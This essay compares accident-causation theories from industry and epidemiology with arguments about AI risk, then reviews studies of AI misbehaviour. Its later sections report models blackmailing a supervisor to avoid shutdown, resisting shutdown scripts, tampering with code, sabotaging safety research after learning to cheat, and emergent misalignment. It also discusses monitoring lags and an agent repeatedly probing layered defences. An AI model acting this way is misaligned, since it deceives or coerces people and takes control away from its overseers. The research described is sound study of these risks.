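During the First World War, the British statisticians Major Greenwood and Hilda Woods studied accidents among women in munitions factories. In a 1919 report they asked whether the accidents were spread among the women by chance. One group was 647 women who worked on high-explosive shells for five weeks.

| Accidents in five weeks | Women | Women expected if all ran the same risk |
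|---|---|---|
| None | 447 | 406 |
| One | 132 | 189 |
| Two | 42 | 44 |
| Three or more | 26 | 8 |

The number of women who had three or more accidents was more than three times what chance would produce. Greenwood and Woods thought the most likely explanation was that some women were more liable to accidents from the start. In the 1920s, psychologists developed this into the theory of *accident proneness*, a lasting personal trait, and looked for tests that would let employers keep accident-prone people away from dangerous work.

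The figures did not establish that much, because the same pattern would appear if some women had more dangerous jobs, or if a first accident left a woman nervous and so more likely to have another. People also made too much of the fact that a minority of workers had all the accidents. In the shell factory, 31% of the women had at least one accident, but only about 37% would have had one if every woman had run the same risk. An employer who dismissed every woman who had had an accident would mostly have dismissed women who had been unlucky.

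Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, first published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931 and later compared an accident to a row of five falling dominoes. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* lists them as ancestry and social environment, a personal fault, an unsafe act or mechanical hazard, the accident, and the injury. Removing one domino stops the ones after it from falling, and Heinrich thought the third was usually the easiest to remove. He attributed 88% of accidents to unsafe acts and 10% to unsafe machines or conditions, and considered the other 2% unavoidable.

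The 88% figure became one of the best-known numbers in workplace safety. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, explains why nobody should rely on it. Heinrich took 12,000 cases from insurance files and 63,000 from factory owners' records, but people who later searched for his data never found it, and such records rarely contain much information about causes. He also attributed each accident to either a person or a machine, never both.

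Pennsylvania officials could attribute an injury to both a hazardous condition and an unsafe act. Among nearly 92,000 injury cases reported there in 1953, 92% of the nonfatal ones involved a hazardous condition and 93% involved an unsafe act, so at least 85% involved both. If officials had been required to choose one cause per case, the share attributed to unsafe acts could have been anywhere from about 8% to 93%, depending on how they chose. Counting AI failures as either misuse or misalignment would have the same problem, because many failures may involve both.

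Manuele describes a death that shows what Heinrich's method leaves out. A factory process gave off a poisonous gas with no colour or smell. The alarm system was old and unreliable, but managers rejected an auditor's recommendation to replace it and then cut the maintenance staff by a third. Workers were required to test for gas before going in, but supervisors let them skip the test. When the alarm failed, a worker who had not tested the air went in and died. Under Heinrich's method, the cause is the skipped test and the remedy is to retrain the workers, which would leave the alarm broken.

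Safety+Health reports that LoMastro, who defends Heinrich, thinks critics misinterpret the theory when they accuse Heinrich of blaming workers. Heinrich's early work did strongly emphasize making machines and workplaces safer. But Manuele also quotes Thomas Krause, a leader of the movement to improve safety by changing workers' behaviour. Krause had once repeated a figure of 80% to 90% himself, but in 2005 he wrote that dividing causes into behaviour and equipment was not useful and could do harm.

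Another of Heinrich's ideas is relevant to any field in which small failures are common and disasters are rare. He estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none, and he thought they generally had the same causes. If so, preventing the small accidents would also prevent the serious ones. American insurance data from 1999 to 2003 do not fit this well. Claims became less common, but the drop in claims worth more than $50,000 was only about a fifth of the drop in claims worth less than $2,000. Manuele thinks that many serious injuries come from unusual combinations of causes that rarely appear in the records of minor ones.

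### Energy as the cause of every injury

In the 1940s, researchers began to study injuries as doctors study epidemics. *From monocausality to systems thinking*, a history of causal ideas in injury research, describes how the epidemiologist John Gordon compared an outbreak of typhoid in a circus troupe with a nightclub fire, both of which produced a sudden burst of cases. But Gordon had trouble saying what in an injury corresponded to the germ. He suggested objects such as a loose board or a glass door, although people can be badly hurt without either.

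In 1961, the experimental psychologist James Gibson wrote that injuries "can be produced only by some energy interchange", whether the energy is mechanical, thermal, electrical, chemical or radiant. William Haddon, a doctor who later ran the American government's road safety programme, independently reached much the same idea three months later. Haddon explains in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980) that energy is the agent of injury in the way that a particular microbe is the agent of an infection. A moving car or a live wire only carries the energy, as a mosquito carries malaria.

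This was a single-cause theory, and Haddon preferred it to what he called a "global web of causation", in which everything that made an injury more likely counted equally. The theory also drew attention away from the victim's mistakes. In 1942 Hugh De Haven had published a study of people who survived falls of 50 to 150 feet, and concluded that the body can withstand great forces if they are brief and well distributed. Injury depends on how quickly the energy reaches the body. Someone travelling at 50 kilometres an hour who hits a rigid steering column and stops within 10 centimetres undergoes an average deceleration of about 98 times gravity. If a seat belt and a crumpling car body stretch the stop to 50 centimetres, the figure falls to about 20. Many people could therefore survive crashes that nobody had managed to prevent.

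Someone who explains every injury by a single cause, energy, can still want many different protections. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* groups Haddon's long list of strategies by where they interrupt the energy. People can produce less of it, for example by building slower cars. They can prevent or soften its release, with safety catches on guns or padded dashboards. They can also keep it away from people, by putting electric lines out of reach, or make people better able to withstand it.

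The theory covers so many injuries partly because Haddon stretched its terms. Drowning and carbon monoxide poisoning don't deliver energy to the body, so he counted them as interference with the body's normal energy exchange, and he treated frostbite as an injury caused by a lack of heat. The theory also explains only the injury, not the event that led to it. For example, investigators can know that mechanical energy killed a train passenger without knowing why the train derailed.

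### Accidents without one broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied such events in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, and somebody had left the valves on the backup supply closed after maintenance. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as it should, then stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They misread what was happening and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water.

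Each of these failures was fairly ordinary, but nobody had foreseen the combination. Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems with two features. The parts interact in ways that operators can't follow, which he called *complex interaction*, and one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in, which he called *tight coupling*. Safety devices may not help, since they add more parts that can interact. He concluded that people should abandon a few technologies, including nuclear power.

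Researchers at Berkeley replied that some organisations run systems like these for years with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and credited constant training and a willingness to let junior staff stop an operation for this. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow's two features are hard to measure and that few major accidents fit the theory. He doubted that even Three Mile Island did. The same type of valve had stuck open at another American plant 18 months earlier, and operators there had made a similar mistake, but the warning never reached the people who needed it. He argued that better management could have prevented the accident.

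The psychologist James Reason gave managers a larger part in the explanation of accidents. In his *Swiss cheese model*, which grew out of his 1990 book *Human Error*, an organisation's defences are like slices of cheese with holes in them. Some holes come from mistakes at the front line, while others come from decisions about design, training or staffing and may go unnoticed for years. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. Cappelen and colleagues borrowed this model for their four ways of surviving AI.

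The derailment of a freight train at Bexley, in London, in 1997 is a simple example. Engineering X's *Bexley train crash* identifies three defences that failed: the track was in poor condition, the wagons were overloaded, and the train was going too fast. Each failure had its own causes. The loaders had instructions to fill the wagons to 75% of their volume, with no justification for the figure. The speedometers read about 10% too low, and the driver had trained at a centre that did not teach the local speed limit for freight trains. Many trains had crossed the same stretch safely, though some were probably overloaded and others were probably speeding.

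Critics say that Reason's picture makes accidents look like a straight path through a row of barriers, when the parts of a real organisation affect each other. They add that it doesn't explain what the holes are or why they line up. Reason and his colleagues replied that he never meant it as a detailed method of analysis, and that he had described several contributing factors coming together, not a sequence. Why the holes line up still matters, because if one decision opened several of them, the defences were not independent. Nuclear engineers found the same problem in common-cause failures.

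### Accidents as failures of control

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, argued in 1997 that people at every level of an organisation adjust their work a little at a time, managers to cut costs and workers to save effort. Each adjustment makes sense to the person who makes it, but unless something counteracts them, the organisation drifts towards the limit of what is safe. Eventually some ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour sets off an accident. Investigators who blame that person will miss the drift, and someone else would probably have set off the same accident later.

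Rasmussen therefore treated accidents as losses of control over dangerous processes. In 2004, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed this idea into a general theory called the *System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes* (STAMP). In STAMP, a safe system must stay within limits called safety constraints. Controllers, which may be people or machines, enforce these constraints by giving instructions and receiving feedback. Each controller relies on a *process model*, its picture of what the system is doing. An accident happens when a constraint goes unenforced, often because a process model is wrong.

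In this theory an accident doesn't need a broken part. One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most probable explanation is that the legs jolted as they unfolded, and their sensors sent a brief signal, as such sensors often do. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors and the software both worked as specified, but the software's model of where the craft was was wrong.

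Accident research did not progress steadily from one cause to many, though people sometimes tell its history that way. The theories of accident proneness and energy transfer each rest on one factor. Perrow's theory attributes accidents to the structure of a system, and Reason's requires several defences to fail. Leveson's theory again explains every accident in the same way, as a failure to enforce a constraint. This explanation is more general, since a careless worker, a weak regulator and a misleading sensor can all be reasons for that failure.

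Leveson's theory is so general that an investigator can find some unenforced constraint after almost any accident. A good fit with past accidents is therefore weak evidence for the theory, by the reasoning that Castellani and colleagues apply to unified theories. A better test is whether people who use it find hazards that others overlook, or prevent more accidents.

### Three methods applied to one derailment

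On 23 February 2007, an express train derailed near Grayrigg in the north of England, killing one passenger and seriously injuring 30 others. It derailed at a set of points, where movable rails can switch a train to another track. Steel bars are supposed to hold those rails the right distance apart, but the bolts on one bar had worked loose. The gap between the movable rail and the fixed rail beside it was also too wide, so passing wheels struck the movable rail and broke the remaining bars. An inspection five days earlier should have revealed the damage. The local track manager had volunteered to do it along with another task, but he forgot to check the points. The records wrongly showed that he had checked them.

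Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, analysed this accident with three methods to find out how much the choice of theory matters. One was the method the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) uses in its investigations, which is based on Reason's model. The others were Rasmussen's AcciMap and Leveson's STAMP.

| Method | What the analyst draws | What it brought out | What the analysts could not fill in |
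|---|---|---|---|
| ATSB model | Events, individual actions, working conditions, safety controls and organisational influences | A few mistakes by individuals, made under poor conditions and weak controls, many of them due to the rail company's approach to maintenance | Why the company had those problems |
| AcciMap | Decisions and their consequences at each level, from the government down to the track | Management decisions about risk, maintenance and access to the track, which left little time for inspections | What part the government played |
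| STAMP | Who was responsible for controlling what, and what information they had | Missing feedback and training: signals could not detect the fault, and nobody had taught maintenance teams the correct gap | Whether changes to the company since 2002 had made an accident more likely |

The three methods produced broadly similar conclusions, all leading from the forgotten inspection to how Network Rail, the company responsible for the track, managed maintenance. The differences were mostly practical. STAMP did the most to make the analyst examine feedback and responsibilities, but it took about twice as long as the other methods and produced several documents instead of a single chart. Underwood and Waterson concluded that the Swiss cheese model was still usable, and that investigators short of time might prefer the ATSB's version.

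The agreement among the three analyses is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would have been. All three relied on the same official report, so anything missing from it was missing from all of them. Waterson did the AcciMap analysis and Underwood did the other two, then they reviewed each other's work until they agreed. They also left out the last stage of Leveson's method, in which the analyst recommends changes, so the study doesn't show whether the three methods would have led the company to make different changes.

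### When one cause replaced a list

In some famous cases, medicine replaced a list of factors with a single cause. In the mid-nineteenth century, doctors blamed cholera on foul air, filth, poverty, diet and the weather. They had evidence for some of this. The statistician William Farr showed that London districts higher above the Thames had lower death rates from cholera, which he attributed to worse air near the river.

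The doctor John Snow suspected that contaminated water spread cholera. In part of south London, two companies had pipes along the same streets and supplied both rich and poor. The Lambeth company had moved its intake upstream, away from most of the city's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall company had not. During the first seven weeks of the 1854 epidemic, Snow counted 315 deaths for every 10,000 houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall and 37 for every 10,000 supplied by Lambeth. Neighbours breathed the same air, so foul air could not explain the difference. Contaminated water could also account for Farr's figures, because low-lying districts tended to have dirtier water. Thirty years later, Robert Koch identified the bacterium responsible.

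Medicine's explanation of peptic ulcers, sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine, changed in a similar way. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed them on stress, smoking, diet and too much acid. Drugs that reduced acid healed the ulcers, but they usually came back. In the early 1980s, the Australian doctors Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found that most ulcer patients had a particular bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in their stomachs. In one of the trials that followed, published in 1993, patients with recurring ulcers took a drug that reduces acid along with either antibiotics to kill the bacterium or a placebo. A year later, the ulcers had returned in 8% of those who took antibiotics and 86% of those who took the placebo.

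Other factors still mattered after both discoveries. Max von Pettenkofer, a German scientist who rejected Koch's theory, drank a culture of cholera bacteria in 1892 and got nothing worse than mild diarrhoea. Most people with *Helicobacter* never develop an ulcer, and common painkillers such as aspirin cause many of the other ulcers. Poverty still strongly affects who drinks contaminated water. But in each disease, one factor explained why several of the others had seemed to matter, and removing it worked better than anything doctors had tried before.

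Researchers have not traced heart disease to a single cause in the same way. Since 1948, a study in Framingham, Massachusetts, has followed residents to see who falls ill. It found that smoking, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and diabetes all raise the risk of a heart attack, but that no single one of them is necessary. Some cardiologists now think that the particles that carry cholesterol are close to a necessary cause. Even if they are right, a patient with high cholesterol still benefits a good deal from quitting smoking. *Causality in epidemiology* (Vineis, 2003) describes how, because of such diseases, epidemiologists moved from single causes to a "web of causation", which Haddon found unhelpful for injuries.

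The philosopher Alex Broadbent compares two models of disease in *Causation and models of disease in epidemiology* (2009). In the *monocausal* model, every case of a disease has the same kind of cause. This model served nineteenth-century medicine very well, but many chronic diseases don't seem to fit it. In the *multifactorial* model, a disease can have any number of causes. Broadbent criticises the first as too strict and the second as too permissive, since almost anything that raises the risk can count as a cause, and listing such causes does little to explain why the cases belong together. Broadbent's *Cancers, viruses, and the contrastive model of disease* defends a third model, which defines a disease by the one or more causes that make the difference between people who are ill and a suitable group of people who are not.

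Snow's comparison of neighbours fits this view, and researchers could compare AI models in a similar way. They could take two models that are alike in most respects, only one of which deceives people, and look for what else differs, rather than try to list everything that might contribute to deception. They might find one feature of training or several.

Definitions can also make a single cause look more important than it is. Before Koch identified the cholera bacterium, doctors used the word "cholera" for various kinds of severe diarrhoea. Afterwards they used it only for cases with that bacterium, so every case of cholera had the same cause by definition. In arguments about AI, someone who counts only deliberate seizures of control as real catastrophes will find that power-seeking is behind all of them, but won't learn from this how many other worrying futures the definition excludes.

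### Searching for hazards before an accident

Nobody can compare a street that had an AI catastrophe with one that did not, so safety researchers have to look for hazards in advance. Leveson's theory comes with a method for this, called *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe its four steps:

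1. List the losses that people want to prevent, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who controls what, through which instructions, and with what feedback.
3. Go through each instruction and ask how it could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or keep it up for too long or not long enough.
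4. Work out why each of these might happen.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied the method to an imaginary AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They based the company on public documents from real developers and assumed it already had monitoring, code review and restrictions on what the agent could do. One loss they list is people losing control of the company's code and computer systems, and one hazard that could lead to it is safeguards that no longer match what the model can do.

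Their control structure has a safety team, a software engineer and the agent itself, with the company's code underneath. The safety team can shut down a running copy of the agent. In the third step, the analysts considered what would happen if the team gave this command only after the agent had done something harmful. They found two ways this could happen without anything breaking. The team might recognise the danger but have to wait for approval, or the warning might sit in a queue before anyone on the team saw it. The second is plausible because real developers have described monitoring that reviews an agent's work only after it finishes a session.

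Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method to see how good safeguards could weaken in everyday use. The same policies govern how engineers use the agent, what the agent may do, how strictly people review its code and what sets off an alarm. If the company grants exceptions to save time and turns off alarms that never seem to find anything, the safeguards weaken together. Rasmussen described this kind of drift, which gives the safeguards a common cause of failure. The same problem arises suddenly when the company replaces the model with a more capable one but keeps monitoring adjusted for the old one.

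In a third analysis, Carlucci and colleagues examined the safety policies that AI companies publish. They found a named role with the authority to widen a model's use before a full audit, but none with the authority to restrict it again. Someone inside the companies may have that authority, but outsiders can't tell, and testing the model would not have revealed the omission.

These results are lists of possible problems. Carlucci and colleagues had no data from inside a company, so they did not estimate how likely or serious each problem was. They expect that other analysts would have drawn the control structure differently. They used language models to suggest many of the scenarios, which may have affected what they considered. They also discarded two ideas that did not hold up. Nobody has yet shown that companies that use this method lose control of their AI systems less often.

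STPA doesn't require the analyst to choose between a single mechanism and a list. Barrett and colleagues' table includes an AI system that obeys commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals, and one that behaves well in tests so that its controllers misjudge it. Both could be examples of power-seeking. The table also includes managers who won't switch off a profitable system, governments that can't agree on rules, and people who react too slowly. Someone who rejects instrumental convergence can cross out a few rows and keep the rest.

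### Where the comparison with AI fails

The accident theories apply most directly to AI companies as organisations, which have deadlines, tired reviewers and managers who want to cut costs, as railways and chemical plants do. The errors that accident researchers made are easy to repeat, but researchers corrected them because they kept getting new cases. Pennsylvania's records undermined Heinrich's 88%, and trials with antibiotics settled most of the argument about ulcers. AI has not caused an existential catastrophe, and after one there might be nobody left to investigate. Carlucci and colleagues rejected methods that depend on numerical estimates partly because there have been no catastrophes from loss of control.

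Researchers can learn from near misses and from experiments on models, but they risk repeating Heinrich's mistake if they assume that minor AI failures have the same causes as catastrophic ones. They may, but if the causes differ, reducing minor failures would not make people much safer. Workplace researchers could check by comparing trends in small and large injury claims. AI researchers can't yet make that comparison because there have been no AI catastrophes.

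Most accident theories also assume that nothing in the system is trying to get past the safeguards. If a hazard has to get through three independent defences, and each has a hole in it 10% of the time, the chance of passing all three on any one occasion is 0.1%. An AI system that could try 1,000 separate times without anyone noticing would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and a better chance if it could tell where the holes were. Carlucci and colleagues say that their method for studying gradual drift assumes people and systems are doing their best, and would not hold for an agent that adapts its behaviour to evade monitoring. Single-mechanism arguments about power-seeking describe such an agent, so the record of industrial accidents is least informative about their defenders' main worry.

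Barrett and colleagues point out that a weaker intelligence sometimes controls a stronger one, as when a chief executive runs an organisation of thousands of people who together know and can do far more. They accept that an AI system might differ in its speed and its capacity for deception, and that there can be no evidence yet about whether their framework would work for AI far more capable than people. Even if it would not work, the framework could still be useful, because designers who try to draw a control structure for such a system and find that none would work have a reason not to build it.

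## Comparing both kinds of argument with how AI systems have failed

AI systems have cheated on tasks, deceived people and ignored shutdown instructions, both in experiments and in ordinary use. Researchers can study these failures to find out whether one tendency causes most of them.

### What each argument predicts

If a tendency to seek power causes most misbehaviour, misbehaving systems should pursue the same few goals, such as staying switched on, gaining access and avoiding supervision, whatever their task. They should also do this more often or more skilfully as they become more capable. If misbehaviour has many causes, it should vary widely, and a remedy for one kind should do little about the others.

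| What researchers can check | If one power-seeking tendency is the cause | If there are several separate causes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one task | Failures serve the same ends | Failures serve different ends, or none |
| Unrelated tasks | A model that misbehaves in one tends to misbehave in others | Misbehaviour in one task is a poor guide to the others |
| More capable models | Misbehaviour becomes more common or more effective, unless training counteracts it | Some kinds become more common and others less |
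| Removing the cause of one misbehaviour | The others disappear too | The others remain |

The second row is the kind of link between facts that Myrvold's measure of unification rewards.

Many observations fit both kinds of argument. On either view, models will sometimes cheat if cheating earns a reward. A model that behaves well in a test may be safe, or it may be waiting for a better opportunity. If developers train away one bad habit and others remain, those may come from the same tendency as the first, or they may have separate causes.

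Neither prediction is very strict. A claim that failures have several causes is compatible with almost any mixture of results, so a varied record is little evidence for a portfolio argument unless somebody named the failures and their causes beforehand. Defenders of the power-seeking argument mostly expect trouble from systems more capable than today's, so weak power-seeking in current models is only modest evidence against their argument.

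### Whether errors are consistent or scattered

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at what happens when a model attempts the same task many times. They wanted to know whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong outcome or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They usually ran each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

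error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. They call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

Suppose an agent's code scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. An agent that fails every time has a bias of 1 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is zero. An agent that fails one run in ten has an average score of 0.9. Its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so variance makes up 90% of its error.

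The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all well behind the best models of late 2026. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired real software, and answered questions about safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected.

The clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Part of the reason could be that hard questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different runs of the same question. Runs with longer reasoning were much less consistent than shorter ones, although about as accurate. Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently in nearly every run.

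The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

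Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their imagined example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, causing a meltdown. They make an exception for goals that developers train into a system by mistakenly rewarding the wrong thing. A more capable model may pursue such a goal more reliably, so they think reward hacking deserves relatively more attention.

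### What the critics say about "incoherence"

Critics reply that benchmark errors are very weak evidence about a model's goals. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong usually lacks the ability to get it right, and its mistake doesn't show whether it would seek power if it could.

The measure also ignores how often a system fails. In the coding example, the agent that never succeeds counts as perfectly coherent, while the one that succeeds nine times out of ten counts as 90% incoherent. A system that almost never made mistakes could have the same incoherence score and still be capable of taking over the world. A good poker player could also score as incoherent, because they vary their play on purpose so that opponents can't predict it. A system that behaved perfectly until it was sure of winning would produce no errors to measure before then.

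Some critics add that companies are trying hard to build agents that can pursue one aim through long and difficult tasks, since such agents are the most useful. One of the researchers replied that companies are reducing total error, which does not determine what the remaining errors look like. The researcher also considers measured trends a better guide to very capable systems than thought experiments. After the criticism, the team revised its public summary to clarify that "incoherence" meant only the share of error due to variance.

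The study has some bearing on power-seeking. A highly skilled system with the wrong goal should usually know which action serves that goal best and choose it every time. Scattered failures are therefore evidence that current models don't combine great skill with a fixed wrong goal, but only slight evidence, because the tasks gave such a goal little chance to affect what the models did.

Another complaint is that variance combines failures that need different remedies, so a "hot mess" would itself involve several mechanisms. An agent on a long task may read a safety warning early and then lose track of it. It may never see the warning because it didn't check a file. Or it may take the warning into account and go ahead anyway. Researchers could separate these cases by rerunning the failures, first with the warning repeated just before the decision and then with a prompt to look for more information.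 If the first change prevented most of the failures, improving the agent's memory would help more than improving its values.

*The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) describes a failure in which a model's answers can stay consistent with one another while gradually moving away from the facts. This failure is neither random nor the pursuit of a wrong goal, and a test with a fixed set of correct answers may not detect it. Kinne has an interest in the problem, having founded a company with a method for detecting such drift. But Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge the underlying limitation. They can measure bias only where they know the right answer, and nobody has a set of correct answers for how much power an AI agent ought to want.

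### Blackmail and shutdown

Other researchers have tested directly whether models protect themselves. In a 2025 experiment that Thorstad describes, a Claude 4 model had access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The experiment was part of a study of what its researchers called *agentic misalignment*.

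According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Anthropic has since reduced the blackmail rate in one of its tests from 65% to 19% by training on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI, and newer Claude models are at or near zero. But in Anthropic's tests of agents, models also secretly tampered with code, helped a user commit fraud, produced misleading transcripts that would bias later decisions, and encouraged a user to share private information.

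*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* attributes the remaining misconduct to the same motive in a new form. Separate causes seem at least as likely. Tampering with code might protect a model's goals, but helping someone commit fraud gives the model no obvious power or safety.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known shutdown experiment. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it answered further problems anyway. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

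The most capable models resisted shutdown most, as a defender of the power-seeking argument would expect. But when the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3. Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs, and its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives the share of runs in which the model complied at once. Under the team's strict standard, even looking at a file first counted as a failure.

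| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (the shutdown notice comes partway through) | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, with a notice that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

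Each figure comes from about 1,000 runs. The clearer instructions also removed all resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. The team concluded that the models were mostly unsure which of two conflicting instructions took priority. If the models had a strong drive to survive, the threat of permanent deletion should have revealed it. The exact wording mattered, though. Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well, including when DeepMind's team tried them.

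A commenter objected that the experiment shows exactly what instrumental convergence predicts. The model had a task, and it tried to stay on because being switched off would have kept it from finishing. A clear instruction outweighed this reasoning but did not remove it, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance.

A member of the team replied that a model might try to stay on because shutdown would interrupt its current task, or because training has given it a lasting tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The first explanation is enough to account for these results. The commenter thought the distinction unnecessary, because a system that reasons this way about maths problems could reason the same way about much larger aims and conclude that it should disempower people.

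They agree on the observation but disagree about how far it extends. The result supports Bostrom's simple point that an agent with unfinished work has a reason to stay on, but it does not show that models would accept a catastrophe to finish that work. Thorstad points out that no model in Palisade's study had to cause serious harm to keep going, that the study used a single task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one of the 13 models.

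### Tests with fewer hints

Critics often object that these experiments are contrived. An email account containing a deadline, a secret and the name of the person to threaten comes close to suggesting blackmail. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) includes a milder scenario with a related problem. An AI system helps organise a climate conference, is told to ensure the "maximum positive impact on climate action", and notices that influential sceptics plan to attend. If it tried to keep them away, it might have developed a harmful goal of its own, or it might only have taken its instructions too literally.

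Models also detect when a situation looks artificial. In a third of the runs where Gemini did not comply immediately, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. When Gemini had advance notice of the shutdown, such failures were rarer, but 89% of them included this reasoning. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore have been an attempt to solve the puzzle.

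Artificial tests can also make models look safer than they are. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning, so a low rate of harmful behaviour is less reassuring if the model has recognised that it is being tested.

Researchers have responded by testing models in more ordinary settings. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) compares earlier tests by realism and calls the shutdown experiment confounded because its results depended so heavily on the prompt. It also reports that earlier work found low rates of scheming under realistic conditions, though the rates were very sensitive to short prompt additions that encouraged the model to act independently. Its own tests use realistic tasks with little encouragement and measure how often agents break a policy to take a useful shortcut.

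*SysAdmin* (2026) found power-seeking in 1.82% of tasks across all the models and conditions tested. A language model judged the tasks, and human reviewers rejected 11 of the 51 cases it had flagged, so the true rate was lower. The researchers also checked that the test could detect power-seeking by explicitly telling models to pursue instrumental goals, and they then found it easily.

These low rates are hard to reconcile with a strong, general drive for power in current models and fit better with an occasional tendency that depends on the situation. Even a rate of 1% would matter if companies gave millions of tasks to agents with access to important systems.

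### Whether different misbehaviours share a cause

The best evidence for a shared cause comes from experiments in which researchers train one bad habit into a model and others follow. In the Anthropic experiment that Amodei cites, published in November 2025, a model that learned to cheat during training also misbehaved in other ways, including sabotaging code meant for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating, but most of the other misconduct disappeared.

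Cheating alone therefore could not have caused the other misconduct. The meaning the cheating had for the model, or the sort of character it implied, seems to have mattered more. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic again found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct.

In a related effect called *emergent misalignment*, a model given further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with security flaws, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers studied *features* in such models, which are patterns of internal activity that represent particular ideas. They found several that represented misaligned characters, including one they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening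 these features made the model misbehave more, and weakening them made it misbehave less. Training on a small amount of harmless data, even on unrelated subjects, could also reverse the misalignment.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results with four open-weight models. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Adjusting features in misaligned models returned their rate of misaligned answers almost to its original level. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found many stories about villains, domination and people who set out to do harm.

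*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) finds the internal pattern corresponding to a "persona" before anyone has made the model misbehave. This answers a sceptic who could object that a "persona" is only a name researchers give to bad behaviour after they have seen it. The paper also cites earlier work in which separately trained misaligned models ended up with nearly the same internal direction.

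In these experiments, different misbehaviours appear together and respond to the same remedy, as the middle column of the table predicts. But their shared cause does not look like instrumental convergence. A model that has come to act like a villain may lie or threaten people because villains do, without reasoning that power would help it achieve a goal. It might still seek power, because many villains do. These results therefore favour a single mechanism over several separate ones for this group of failures, but not the mechanism that most single-mechanism arguments use.

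The effect is also less general than the first reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that the rate of misaligned answers in the original work was 20% on the selected questions but only 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had chosen in advance. Its own test asks models to complete 240 unfinished sentences covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. Seven of the models tested, some of them very large, showed no emergent misalignment.

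Averages can also hide differences between behaviours. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures each behaviour separately and compares it with the rate before the harmful training. Gemma-4-31B already gave misaligned answers on deception about 70% of the time before that training, so the rate had little room to rise. Someone who looked only at the score after training might attribute deception that was already present to emergent misalignment.

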